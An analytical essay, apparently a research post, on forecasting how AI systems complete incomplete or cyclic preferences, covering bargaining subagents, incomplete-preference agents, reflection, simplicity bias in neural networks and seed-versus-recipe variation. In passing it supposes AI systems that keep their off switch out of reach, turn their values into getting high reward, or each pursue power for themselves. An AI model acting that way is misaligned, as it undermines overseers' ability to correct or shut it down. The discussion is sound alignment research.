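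The number of coin tosses explains most of this. A fair toss has one bit of entropy, so if tosses are the only source of chance, the effective number is at most 2 raised to the average number of tosses. A system that fills from the top needs two tosses on average to place B, which gives a limit of 2² = 4. Repeated halving needs about 6.6, which gives a limit of 2^6.6, or about 96. An uneven toss adds less than one bit, and a comparison that the system settles for a reason it would always find convincing adds none. The number of revisions left to chance therefore sets an upper limit on the spread, however many completions there are.

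### What equal odds would take

A system that chooses with even odds at every step may not reach every completion equally often. To estimate completion counts from a sample, Beichl and Jensen (2019), in *A Sequential Importance Sampling Algorithm for Estimating Linear Extensions*, needed to know how likely each completion is when a program fills the ranks from the top. With even odds, that probability is one divided by the product of the numbers of candidates at each step, so completions that involve more open choices are less likely.

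One of their corrections makes the program choose each candidate with probability proportional to the number of options that must rank below it, plus one for the candidate itself. In the A+ example, A+ counts for two and B for one, so A+ takes first place with probability 2/3 and all three completions are equally likely. The correction is exact if the starting preferences never place the same option below two candidates for the same place. In the longer example, it requires the system to favour the best ranked option over B by 100 to 1 for first place.

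It is hard to see why a system would do this. The odds of 100 to 1 reflect how many worse options are on the list, not the merits of the two options. Beichl and Jensen show that, for starting preferences in general, the ideal rule weights each candidate by the number of completions that begin with it. A system that followed this rule would have to use completion counts to decide what it wants.

The system could also get equal odds by drawing whole rankings at random and discarding any that contradict an existing preference. This is easy with three options, where it would keep half of the six possible rankings. With 101 options, it would discard about 10¹⁵⁸ rankings on average before finding one to keep.

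A third route follows the sampling method that Huber improved. The system starts with any completion and repeatedly picks two neighbouring options at random, swapping them with a probability of 1/2 unless it has a settled preference between them. In the long run, every completion turns up equally often. But if B starts at the top of a list of 100, the system picks a pair that includes B only once or twice in a hundred tries, and B then drifts up and down at random. It takes several hundred thousand tries before B's starting place stops mattering. The system has to commit itself at some point to consolidate its goals, and if it does so sooner than that, B will usually still be near where it began.

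### Repairing a cycle

A system with a cyclic preference has to give up at least one judgment, and its method for choosing which to drop can remove all uncertainty about the result. Suppose it prefers A over B, B over C and C over A. It can reach three different rankings by dropping just one of these judgments. Suppose also that it picks A over B 95 times in 100, B over C 90 times and C over A 60 times, and that it measures a judgment's strength by this frequency. If it drops the weakest judgment, it always ends with A ≻ B ≻ C. The count is three, but the effective number is one because two copies of the system are certain to agree.

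An observer who doesn't know the strengths might still give each ranking a one-third chance. But copies of the system would reach different rankings only if the strengths varied from copy to copy, or if the two weakest judgments were so close in strength that small measurement errors could change which one the system drops.

The result also depends on the revision rule. A system might accept judgments in the order it forms them and reject any that would complete a cycle. It would then give up whichever judgment in the cycle it formed last, however strong that judgment is.

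Even two rules that both take account of strength can disagree once several cycles overlap. Suppose an agent has the following preferences among four options:

| Judgment | Strength |
|---|---|
| B over C, B over D, C over D | 6 each |
| A over B | 5 |
| C over A, D over A | 3 each |

Every cycle here runs through A over B and then back to A from C or D. If the system drops the weakest judgment in each cycle, it drops C over A and D over A and ends with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D. If it drops as little total strength as possible, it drops only A over B, losing 5 rather than 6, and ends with B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, which puts A last instead of first. Each rule always produces the same ordering, so all the spread in a population of such systems would come from differences in the rule.

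### Subagents that bargain

The methods considered so far stand in for whatever a real system would do, but some AI safety researchers have proposed specific mechanisms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. His proposal would be of little use if capable systems filled the gaps in their preferences, and *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, argues that they have a reason to.

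They picture an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto. The committee prefers one option to another only if all its members do. In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for one with a different topping.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
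| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. This is the A+ example again, with pepperoni as A+, mushroom as A and anchovy as B. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes get stuck with mushroom when both would rather have pepperoni.

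John and David can do better with a contract in which John gives up his veto on mushroom-to-anchovy swaps and David gives up his on anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. The committee then ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If this would be unfair to one of them, they can randomize whether one of the vetoes lapses. Wentworth and Lorell choose the probability so that the pair get anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni when they would have gotten mushroom.

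Suppose the pair start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have. The table shows, in sixty-fourths, the chance of each final pizza and the gain in each person's expected utility.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's gain | John's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
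| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 1 | 7 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3 | 3 |

Under the last agreement, the committee ranks anchovy in the middle two times in three and level with pepperoni otherwise. It never ranks anchovy strictly above pepperoni or strictly below mushroom, although those are two of the three strict completions. The most likely completion is the one with B in the middle, which had a weight of only 0.5 per cent in the picnic example.

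Both people could accept probabilities other than 2/3. If John gives up his veto for certain, both gain as long as David gives up his with a probability above 5/12. David gets nearly all the benefit when his probability is just above 5/12, and John gets most of it when David is certain to give up his veto. The weight on the middle completion could therefore be anything from about 42 to 100 per cent, depending on who bargains harder. It also depends on the environment, since with two offers instead of three, the same recipe has both of them give up their vetoes for certain.

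Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they haven't established which completions a system would reach when it has many gaps, and they call what remains a bargaining problem. They also list conditions under which the deal could fail. For example, if John and David expect different offers, there may be no probability that both find attractive. Under their argument, agents of this kind have a motive to complete their preferences, but the outcome depends on bargaining power and expected opportunities, which the completion count doesn't include.

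### Agents that keep their gaps

On the opposing view, an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without losing anything. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, considers an agent with such gaps that swaps A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves it worse off. Its preferences didn't force it to make either swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it would then refuse A and keep B.

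Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent against every money pump for incomplete preferences and never requires it to act against a preference. The second claim assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict what it would do later. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences. On their view, it is enough that an agent's preferences could be extended to a coherent ranking, and the agent doesn't have to adopt any such completion.

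Petersen (2023) turned the idea into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs concern the agent's own preferences, so they don't directly contradict the pizza example, where the gains go to separate subagents.

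An agent following this rule might still gradually come to act as if it had a complete ranking. After swapping A+ for B and refusing A, it looks like an agent that prefers B to A. Petersen argues that this appearance is misleading when the agent can foresee its choices. If a mule that cannot rank hay against water sets off at random towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. For agents that meet choices they had not foreseen, Petersen proves that some gaps in their ranking survive however many choices they face. If the options fall into several groups, and the agent can rank all the options within each group but none across groups, then at least one option from each group remains open.

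Wentworth replied that the rule moves the completion to the start instead of preventing it, because an agent that picks one plan at the outset and follows it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the same agent, given A+, A and B again, might take B the first time and A+ the next, which no single strict ranking can describe. They eventually narrowed the disagreement to whether gaps in the agent's preferences would still show in its behaviour. Wentworth cares about this because a shutdown proposal depends on behaviour, and a gap that existed only in theory would not help if the agent had already committed to a plan that kept its off switch out of reach.

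The dispute matters for forecasts because a completion count includes only the cases in which every gap closes. In the A+ example, a system could stop at any of six points, and only three of them are completions. In the other three, the system settles nothing, only that A+ is above B, or only that B is above A. Any weighting on the three completions therefore assumes full consolidation, and the probability of full consolidation needs its own evidence. Neither side has shown what trained systems do, and the two arguments are compatible. An agent made of separate interests with vetoes may have something to gain from closing a gap, while an agent whose values don't settle a question may have no reason to.

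It may also be hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the people who supply preference data for AI training generally have to choose one of the options and cannot answer that the options are incomparable. A test that forces a system to choose has the same defect, because it will produce a full set of choices even from a system whose preferences still have gaps.

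### Reflection that depends on its route

When people reconsider their values, they reflect, read, argue and have experiences that change them. This process is less orderly than bargaining or applying a choice rule. If AI systems consolidate their goals in a similar way, their revision paths may be much harder to write down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the results of self-revision to be unpredictable. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they argue that an AI system will judge changes to its preferences by its current preferences, so a small initial difference can grow into a large one. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it later if not then. Similarly, a chance turn in the reasoning of an early self-modifying system might let one odd preference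 win out over all the others.

These are anecdotes about people, and memories of formative moments are not a controlled test. Still, a process that feeds its results back into itself is plausibly sensitive to small differences. It is less clear that the endpoints will vary widely. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples suggests a common direction. They expect that a system with an impulse of curiosity but no fondness for the impulse will replace it with explicit calculations of what information is worth. If so, many systems that start with different degrees of curiosity will end up with none. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect almost any system to correct its factual errors, because accurate predictions serve almost any goal.

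Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives a more specific reason why early accidents could matter. This kind of reflection stops when the system no longer wants to change its values. That depends only on the values it holds by then, and many different sets of values could meet this condition. Suppose a system is trying to balance respect for existing cultures against individual freedom. If it ever drops one of them, the problem becomes much easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to return.

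Permanently losing values during self-revision would make some endpoints far more common than their number suggests. Suppose a system has two values, and each round of reflection has a 1 per cent chance of permanently eliminating one of them, with either equally likely to go. The probability that the system still has both is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and below 1 per cent after 500. There may be thousands of ways to balance the two values and only two ways to abandon one of them, but nearly all the probability ends up on those two. An early accident determines which one a system reaches, so the outcome is unpredictable even though the probability is heavily concentrated. Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which a system comes to treat its old values as cases of something simpler, would also concentrate the results, though for a different reason.

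Philosophers have faced the same problem in trying to say what is good for a person. On one popular view, it is whatever the person would value after an ideal process of reflection, with full information and clear thinking. But there may be many such processes. The order in which someone reads novels or has experiences may change the values they end up with, even if they eventually read and experience all the same things. Full information doesn't obviously help, because facts alone don't settle how to weigh one value against another.

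It is also hard to identify one route as correct. A person's present views about how to reflect may conflict. If the correct route is one the person would endorse after reflecting, many routes would qualify, since someone who has come to care only about making paperclips will probably approve of whatever led them to it. All the reasonable routes may still lead to much the same place, but that would have to be shown, and a list of possible endpoints would not show it.

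To predict how a group of AI systems will turn out, we need to know only which routes of reflection they will take and how much those routes differ. We don't need to know which route is best, though we may need to know that to say what a person ought to value. If a developer runs many copies of one system through the same reflection in the same order, with no randomness, they will all arrive at the same values, even if those values depend heavily on the route. If the copies have different experiences along the way, that dependence could lead them to different values. Experiments in which language models revise their own values can begin to test which of these happens.

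## Are simpler completions more likely?

Systems could also end up agreeing because some rankings are easier to represent than others. "Honest replies before dishonest ones, and shorter replies first among equally honest ones" takes one line to state. To describe a ranking of the same replies that has no pattern, we have to list every reply in order. If consolidation favours rankings with short descriptions, a few simple completions could together be more likely than a very large number of complicated ones.

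### Weighting by length of description

The usual way to make this exact comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction. In its simplest form, it gives each possibility a weight of 2^(−L), where L, the possibility's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. If we choose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin, we get a particular 10-bit program with probability 2^(−10). Short programs are therefore the ones we have a substantial chance of typing at random, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) put it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. We then divide each completion's weight by the total for all completions, so that the weights sum to 1.

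Suppose a starting preference has one completion with a 10-bit description and 2²⁰ (about a million) with 30-bit descriptions. The simple completion has a weight of 2^(−10). The others have a weight of 2^(−30) each, which adds up to 2²⁰ × 2^(−30) = 2^(−10). The simple completion therefore gets half the probability. Whether the system reaches the simple completion contributes one bit of entropy. Which of the others it reaches contributes 20 bits half the time, or 10 bits on average. The total is 11 bits, which gives an effective number of 2¹¹, or 2,048. Two systems reach the same completion about a quarter of the time, and it is almost always the simple one. With equal weights, the effective number would be over a million and the chance of agreement about one in a million.

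The result depends on how many complicated completions there are, so the count still matters:

| Number of 30-bit completions | Probability of the 10-bit completion | Effective number | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 0.999 | 1.01 | 0.998 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.5 | 2,048 | 0.25 |
| 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.03 | 23 million | 0.001 |

A 20-bit advantage is worth a factor of about a million, and 34 million rivals are enough to swamp it.

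### Rankings built from features

Structure in the options can also make some rankings simpler. Suppose an assistant has to rank eight possible replies, one for each combination of honest or dishonest, kind or unkind, and brief or long. There are 8! = 40,320 strict rankings. But suppose the assistant scores each reply by adding up a weight for each of the three features it has (honest, kind, brief). Only 96 strict rankings can come from such scores:

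- Each weight is positive or negative, depending on whether the assistant likes the feature, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sign patterns.
- Ignoring signs, the three weights can come in 6 orders of size.
- The largest weight is either bigger or smaller than the other two combined, which gives 2 cases.

The product is 8 × 6 × 2 = 96, and nothing else about the ranking is left open. For example, an assistant that likes all three features, honesty most and brevity least, ranks the reply with all three first, then the honest and kind one, then the honest and brief one. The last three places go, in order, to the reply that is only kind, the one that is only brief and the one with none of the three features. Fourth and fifth place go to the reply that is only honest and the one that is kind and brief but dishonest, in an order that depends on whether honesty outweighs the other two features together.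 If the assistant dislikes a feature, the same argument works with the feature's absence in its place.

An assistant with an incomplete preference would normally have settled some comparisons already. Suppose it likes each of three features, other things being equal, but has never weighed one against another. Its preference has 48 completions, and 12 of them can be produced by giving each feature a weight and ranking combinations of features by total weight. With a fourth feature, there are 1,680,384 completions, of which only 336 can be produced this way.

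For each group of rankings of eight replies, the table gives the average distance between two rankings drawn uniformly at random from that group. The largest possible distance is 28, the number of pairs of replies.

| Group | Number of rankings | Average ranking distance |
|---|---|---|
| All strict rankings | 40,320 | 14 |
| All that come from weights | 96 | 14 |
| Completions for an assistant that likes all three features | 48 | 3.5 |
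| Those completions that come from weights | 12 | 3.8 |

Limiting the assistant to weights makes exact agreement 420 times as likely in the first case, but it doesn't change the average distance. This is because the 96 rankings include the exact reverse of each one, since an assistant could have the same weights with the opposite signs. Knowing which features the assistant likes does lower the average distance, but we can't infer that from simplicity, because "prefer dishonest replies" is about as short as "prefer honest replies".

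A preference for simplicity also doesn't exclude the other 40,224 rankings. Suppose a language uses its first bit to mark whether a ranking comes from weights, and then describes the rankings of each kind as efficiently as possible. Half the probability goes to the 96 rankings that come from weights, which makes each of them 419 times as likely as each of the rest. The effective number of rankings is still about 3,900, because the other half of the probability is spread over so many rankings.

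### Trading old judgments for simpler values

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how a mind might move towards simple rankings, by coming to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism, which starts from much the same moral intuitions as other views and ends with one value, maximising welfare, that covers many of them.

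Utilitarians also have to give up some of the intuitions they started with. Ngo describes systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism (preserving existing values and goals). A coherent completion of an incomplete preference is fully conservative, because by definition it keeps every comparison already made. An agent that cares enough about simplicity may therefore end up with a ranking that isn't one of the completions.

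This can happen to the assistant with eight replies. Suppose it prefers kind replies to brief ones when they are honest, but brief replies to kind ones when they are dishonest, perhaps because people are more likely to believe a kind lie. No set of weights fits both judgments, since each depends only on whether kindness or brevity has the larger weight. Some rankings keep both judgments, but they need a more complicated rule. If the assistant switches to weights, it must reverse one of the judgments. Any probability distribution over completions gives that outcome zero probability, because completions keep all existing judgments. Whether the assistant switches depends on how much it values keeping a judgment compared with having a simpler ranking. If a simpler ranking saves 20 bits and contradicts three earlier judgments, an agent will adopt it if it values each judgment at five bits, but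 not at ten.

The same starting value can also fit into more than one simple scheme, depending on what else the system values. Ngo suggests that an AI that values obedience and human morality might turn them into the goal of doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting, while one that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might turn them into the goal of getting high reward.

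Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. If a system that values acquiring resources is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource, "acquiring money" earns the same reward and may be simpler, so the broader value can disappear. Concretization can also remove a value left over after a system has merged all its others, because keeping that one value adds disproportionate complexity.

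Ngo's examples come mostly from the history of science and human morality, and Ngo warns against relying too much on morality. People rarely try to systematize their taste in food, for example. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be, if anything, more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room and more data than brains do and so less need to use either sparingly. That would keep more of their outcomes among the listed completions, but also weaken the tendency towards simple ones.

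### The simplicity bias of neural networks

There is more direct evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) argued that simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, so randomly chosen weights tend to produce something simple. This may be partly because a disproportionate share of a wide network's settings do only what a much narrower network could do. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof of this for one common type of network.

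Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how strong the bias has to be. They used functions that take seven yes/no inputs and give one yes/no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and estimated each resulting function's complexity by how well its table of answers compressed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The number of functions grows as 2^K, which cancelled this fall, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

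They could also weaken the bias by drawing the weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were then still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network was far more likely to produce a complex function because there were so many more of them. The 10-bit completion and its 30-bit alternatives involve the same tradeoff between how likely each one is and how many there are.

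In the experiment most like completing a preference, the researchers gave networks the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit those answers. A learner that picked among them with equal probability did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks with the strong bias did much better when the correct function was simple. Equal weighting is therefore a poor description of how these networks fill in the missing answers, though gradient training need not produce functions with the same probabilities as random weights do.

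Even with this bias, the networks settled on many different functions across 1,000 training runs from different starting weights. An idealised calculation shows how much variety an exact 2^(−K) bias allows. Suppose there are 128 levels of complexity, each with the same total probability, and that the number of functions doubles from one level to the next, starting with a single function. Two random draws then agree about once in 8,000 times, vastly more often than if every function were equally likely. But the effective number of functions is still about 2 × 10²¹, because half the probability lies on the 64 most complex levels, which contain so many functions that each one is very improbable.

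The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. They used a program to search for formulas that worked well on each of more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, the program found little improvement over the standard formulas. For predicting numerical values and for tabular data, it found formulas that let networks learn more complex functions, and accuracy rose. Developers who want better performance on such tasks therefore have a reason to weaken the bias.

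More training data can also override the bias towards simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as minimising the length of its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. The rule's length is fixed, but the correction grows with the number of examples. A 10-bit rule that needs a tenth of a bit of correction per example has a smaller total than a perfect 30-bit rule with fewer than 200 examples, and a larger total with more than 200. The researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy but less reliable clue, and watermarks were a reliable clue that the networks could use only by memorising many patterns. As the data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. If preferences behave in the same way, simplicity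 has most influence on pairs of options about which training provides little evidence, which probably include many of the pairs still unranked when training ends.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a tighter link between the size of a network's weights and the complexity of the function it computes. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero. Musat considers networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store each weight with fixed precision. For complex functions, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function is proportional to K/log₂ K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof uses the fact that a short program can list the positions and values of a few non-zero weights, and that the pattern of a few non-zero weights can store a short program.

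The best possible result of training with a suitable amount of weight decay is therefore nearly as compact as the best result under 2^(−K) weighting. The theorem doesn't establish how often training gets near that optimum. Musat also proves that random weights don't provide those probabilities in any simple way. If we draw each weight independently in larger and larger networks of this kind, either networks with small weights are almost never drawn, or nearly all the networks produce no output at all.

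A bias towards simple functions doesn't by itself imply a bias towards simple goals. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's overall behaviour. Ngo points out that a simple value such as maximising welfare may need complex strategies, so a system with simpler values isn't necessarily simpler overall. A bias towards simple behaviour could even favour a collection of habits over a single overarching goal. Experiments on seven-input functions can't settle this, because those functions have no goals whose complexity could be measured separately.

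### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another once it has an interpreter, so translating a description adds at most the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for every description, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that it can be arbitrarily large. The 20-bit gap in the earlier example is less than three characters of ordinary text. If a change of language adds 25 bits to the simple completion and nothing to the others, the simple completion's probability falls from one half to about one in 34 million.

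Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any weighting is a simplicity weighting in some language. That language gives each possibility a code of about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability we want it to have. For example, equal weights on 2²⁰ completions correspond to a language that describes each in 20 bits. So "simpler completions are more likely" yields no prediction until someone specifies the language, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that the search for a universal prior, a starting weighting that would suit every learner, has failed.

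For prediction, the choice of language matters less as evidence comes in. If a language makes the best available theory 20 bits longer than necessary, a Solomonoff-style predictor incurs at most about 20 bits of extra error in total, however long it runs. But a system settling an open preference may have no stream of outcomes to correct it. If its language favours an odd way of ranking picnics against bowling, its later observations may not count against that ranking.

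Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner already has access to. In their example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows the play or where to find it. Ngo similarly argues that values are simple if an agent can express them in concepts it already uses to predict the world. It would be strange, for example, to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. On this approach, the language used to measure length depends on the system, so researchers could in principle investigate it, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose it arbitrarily. Systems with different knowledge can therefore have different simplest completions.

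### What the word "simplicity" explains

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to using simplicity to explain why networks generalise. A theorem in classical learning theory connects simplicity with reliable learning, but the simplicity is a property of the whole class of models a learner can choose from. If the class is too limited to fit every possible dataset, good performance in training is probably a sign of good performance on new data. The individual models needn't be simple, so a small class of very complicated models has this guarantee. The family of sine curves sin(αx) lacks it because the family is so flexible, even though it has only one adjustable number.

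Recent explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single model a network ends up with, measured by small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these properties. They argue that calling them "simplicity" disguises a substantial assumption about which models are good as an application of Occam's razor. One could defend the assumption by arguing that the world is simple, that people collect data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or that particular fields such as image recognition have the right structure. They don't endorse any of these defences.

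A forecast about consolidation can survive this objection because it requires only that systems tend to reach simple goals, not that those goals are good or correct. Whether systems do so depends on how they work. But the objection does mean we can't infer that a network will settle on simple goals just because it generalises well. The property that helps it recognise images might be smoothness, and a smooth function of pixels has no obvious connection with a short description of what to want.

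### Simplicity can't separate values from mistakes

The starting preference may itself be in doubt. If a system's choices run in a circle, some may reflect what it values while others are errors, and the rankings it could reach depend on which are which. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could sort this out by looking for the simplest explanation. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all its biases. Their observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. Even so, several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

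- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner is perfect.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every correct explanation has to generate anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any sensible explanation has a mirror image of similar length, in which the agent has the opposite goals and chooses the actions that serve them worst. Someone who saves money every month might want to be well off and plan sensibly, or want to be poor and plan as badly as possible.

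The sensible explanation could still be the shortest if the agent contains something like values and a planner. The absurd ones would then be slightly longer, because they would have to generate the behaviour in the same way and add an extra step. The argument may also prove too much. We could explain the history of the universe by initial conditions that already contain every event and laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that physicists can't use simplicity to find the real laws. But an explanation in physics can succeed by making the right predictions, whereas someone who wants to know an agent's values needs the division between values and errors to be right. If the sensible explanation were three bits shorter than its mirror image, which reverses every preference, the odds in its favour would be only 8 to 1.

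Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer can't tell from behaviour alone what counts as a mistake, and needs extra assumptions to decide. A system that consolidates its values by studying its own past choices could face the same problem. Two such systems with identical histories and the same preference for simplicity might reach different rankings because they made different assumptions about which of their choices were errors.

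### Shared and different concepts

In the example with one 10-bit completion and 2²⁰ longer ones, two systems that use the same language agree a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that the second system has different concepts, so that a different completion takes 10 bits and the first system's shortest completion takes 30. Each system is still as predictable on its own, with an effective number of 2,048. But the chance that they agree falls to about one in 1.4 million, lower than under equal weights, because simplicity concentrates each system's probability on a different completion.

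Simplicity would therefore draw systems together if they share their concepts and starting judgments, give similar weight to keeping those judgments, and have one available goal that is much simpler than the rest. Systems that learn from the same human writing share many of these concepts and judgments. Ngo also expects even superintelligent systems to have concepts at many levels of detail, so that goals such as maximising power would be fairly simple for all of them, and human flourishing might be nearly as simple. But several similarly simple goals would still divide the probability. If there were only four possible completions, all equally simple, two systems would agree only a quarter of the time, even if they shared every concept.

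A shared description doesn't guarantee a shared goal either. If two systems both settle on "gain as much power as possible", and each means power for itself, they have adopted the same short rule. But each would rank an outcome where it controls everything above one where the other does.

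## Which completions does the training process favour?

Training gives an AI system its concepts, its starting judgments and its habits of reflection, so we can also define the probability of a completion as the share of training runs that lead to it. A run is one use of a recipe, meaning the network design, data, rewards and schedule a developer chooses. Runs of the same recipe differ by chance. The random seed, a number that starts off the computer's random choices, sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the sample of data also depends partly on luck. If a system consolidates its preferences only after training, we follow each run until those preferences settle.

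Weighting completions by the share of seeds that lead to them doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, because developers do pick seeds more or less at random, which makes that share a fact about the recipe. But developers don't pick recipes at random, so to forecast the goals of AI systems in general, we also have to decide how much weight to give each recipe, perhaps based on the number of systems that developers build with it.

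### Seeds and recipes

Ten developers might each use one recipe, with their systems reaching only ten completions in total. The variation could come entirely from the recipes, with every run of a recipe reaching the same completion and no two recipes sharing one. It could also come entirely from the seeds, with each recipe's runs spread evenly over all ten completions.

| Where the differences lie | Agreement probability, same recipe | Agreement probability, whole population | Effective number, same recipe | Effective number, whole population |
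|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between recipes | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Between seeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The entropy of the whole population equals the average entropy within a recipe plus the number of bits we gain by learning which recipe produced a system. Here the total is 3.3 bits whether the differences lie between recipes or between seeds. But a developer that has trained one system can predict how its next one will turn out only if the differences lie between recipes.

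All copies of a trained model come from a single training run. A company could deploy a million of them, and they would start with the same preferences, no matter how much the random seed had influenced those preferences.

We can estimate these measures without listing the completions. Twenty runs of one training recipe with different seeds give 190 pairs of systems. The share of pairs that agree estimates the agreement probability, and the average distance between the two rankings in a pair estimates the average ranking distance. The effective number of completions is harder to estimate because twenty runs can miss many rare ones.

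### Counting networks instead of outcomes

Hubinger objected to Belrose and Pope that a sound counting argument should count networks, not the functions they compute. If training does little more than land on one of the networks that fit the data, a network drawn at random from that group should behave much like a trained one. The volume hypothesis similarly holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that don't, and that training finds them mainly for that reason.

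Two earlier tests of the hypothesis had conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network got every training example right, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used a method from physics to estimate how common different networks are, and found that the typical network that fits the training data often does about as well on new data as a trained one, or better. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested training sets of sizes in between in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

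Drawing networks at random is hopeless for this purpose. A program that guessed blindly among ten categories would get 30 images right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Pakman and colleagues instead used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. They sorted these settings into cells by accuracy on the training images and on new images, and estimated the number in each cell with the Wang–Landau algorithm:

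1. Start from some network, with an estimate of 1 for every cell.
2. Flip a few weights, usually between three and nine. If the new network's cell has a lower estimate than the old one's, move there. If it has a higher estimate, move with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by a factor, at first about 2.72, which makes a return less likely.
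4. Once the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace the factor with its square root. Continue until the factor is almost exactly 1.

Random flips lead into a crowded cell more often than into a sparse one, so the crowded cell's estimate has to grow until it offsets this difference. The final estimates are proportional to the number of networks in each cell. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

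The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, each with ten categories. Pakman and colleagues found the most common accuracy on new images among networks that got every training image right. A network drawn at random from this group would have almost exactly that accuracy. They compared it with the accuracy from gradient training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, using either all the training images at once (full) or small batches. Each cell below gives the percentage of new images labelled correctly under random sampling, full gradient training and batch training, in that order.

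| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
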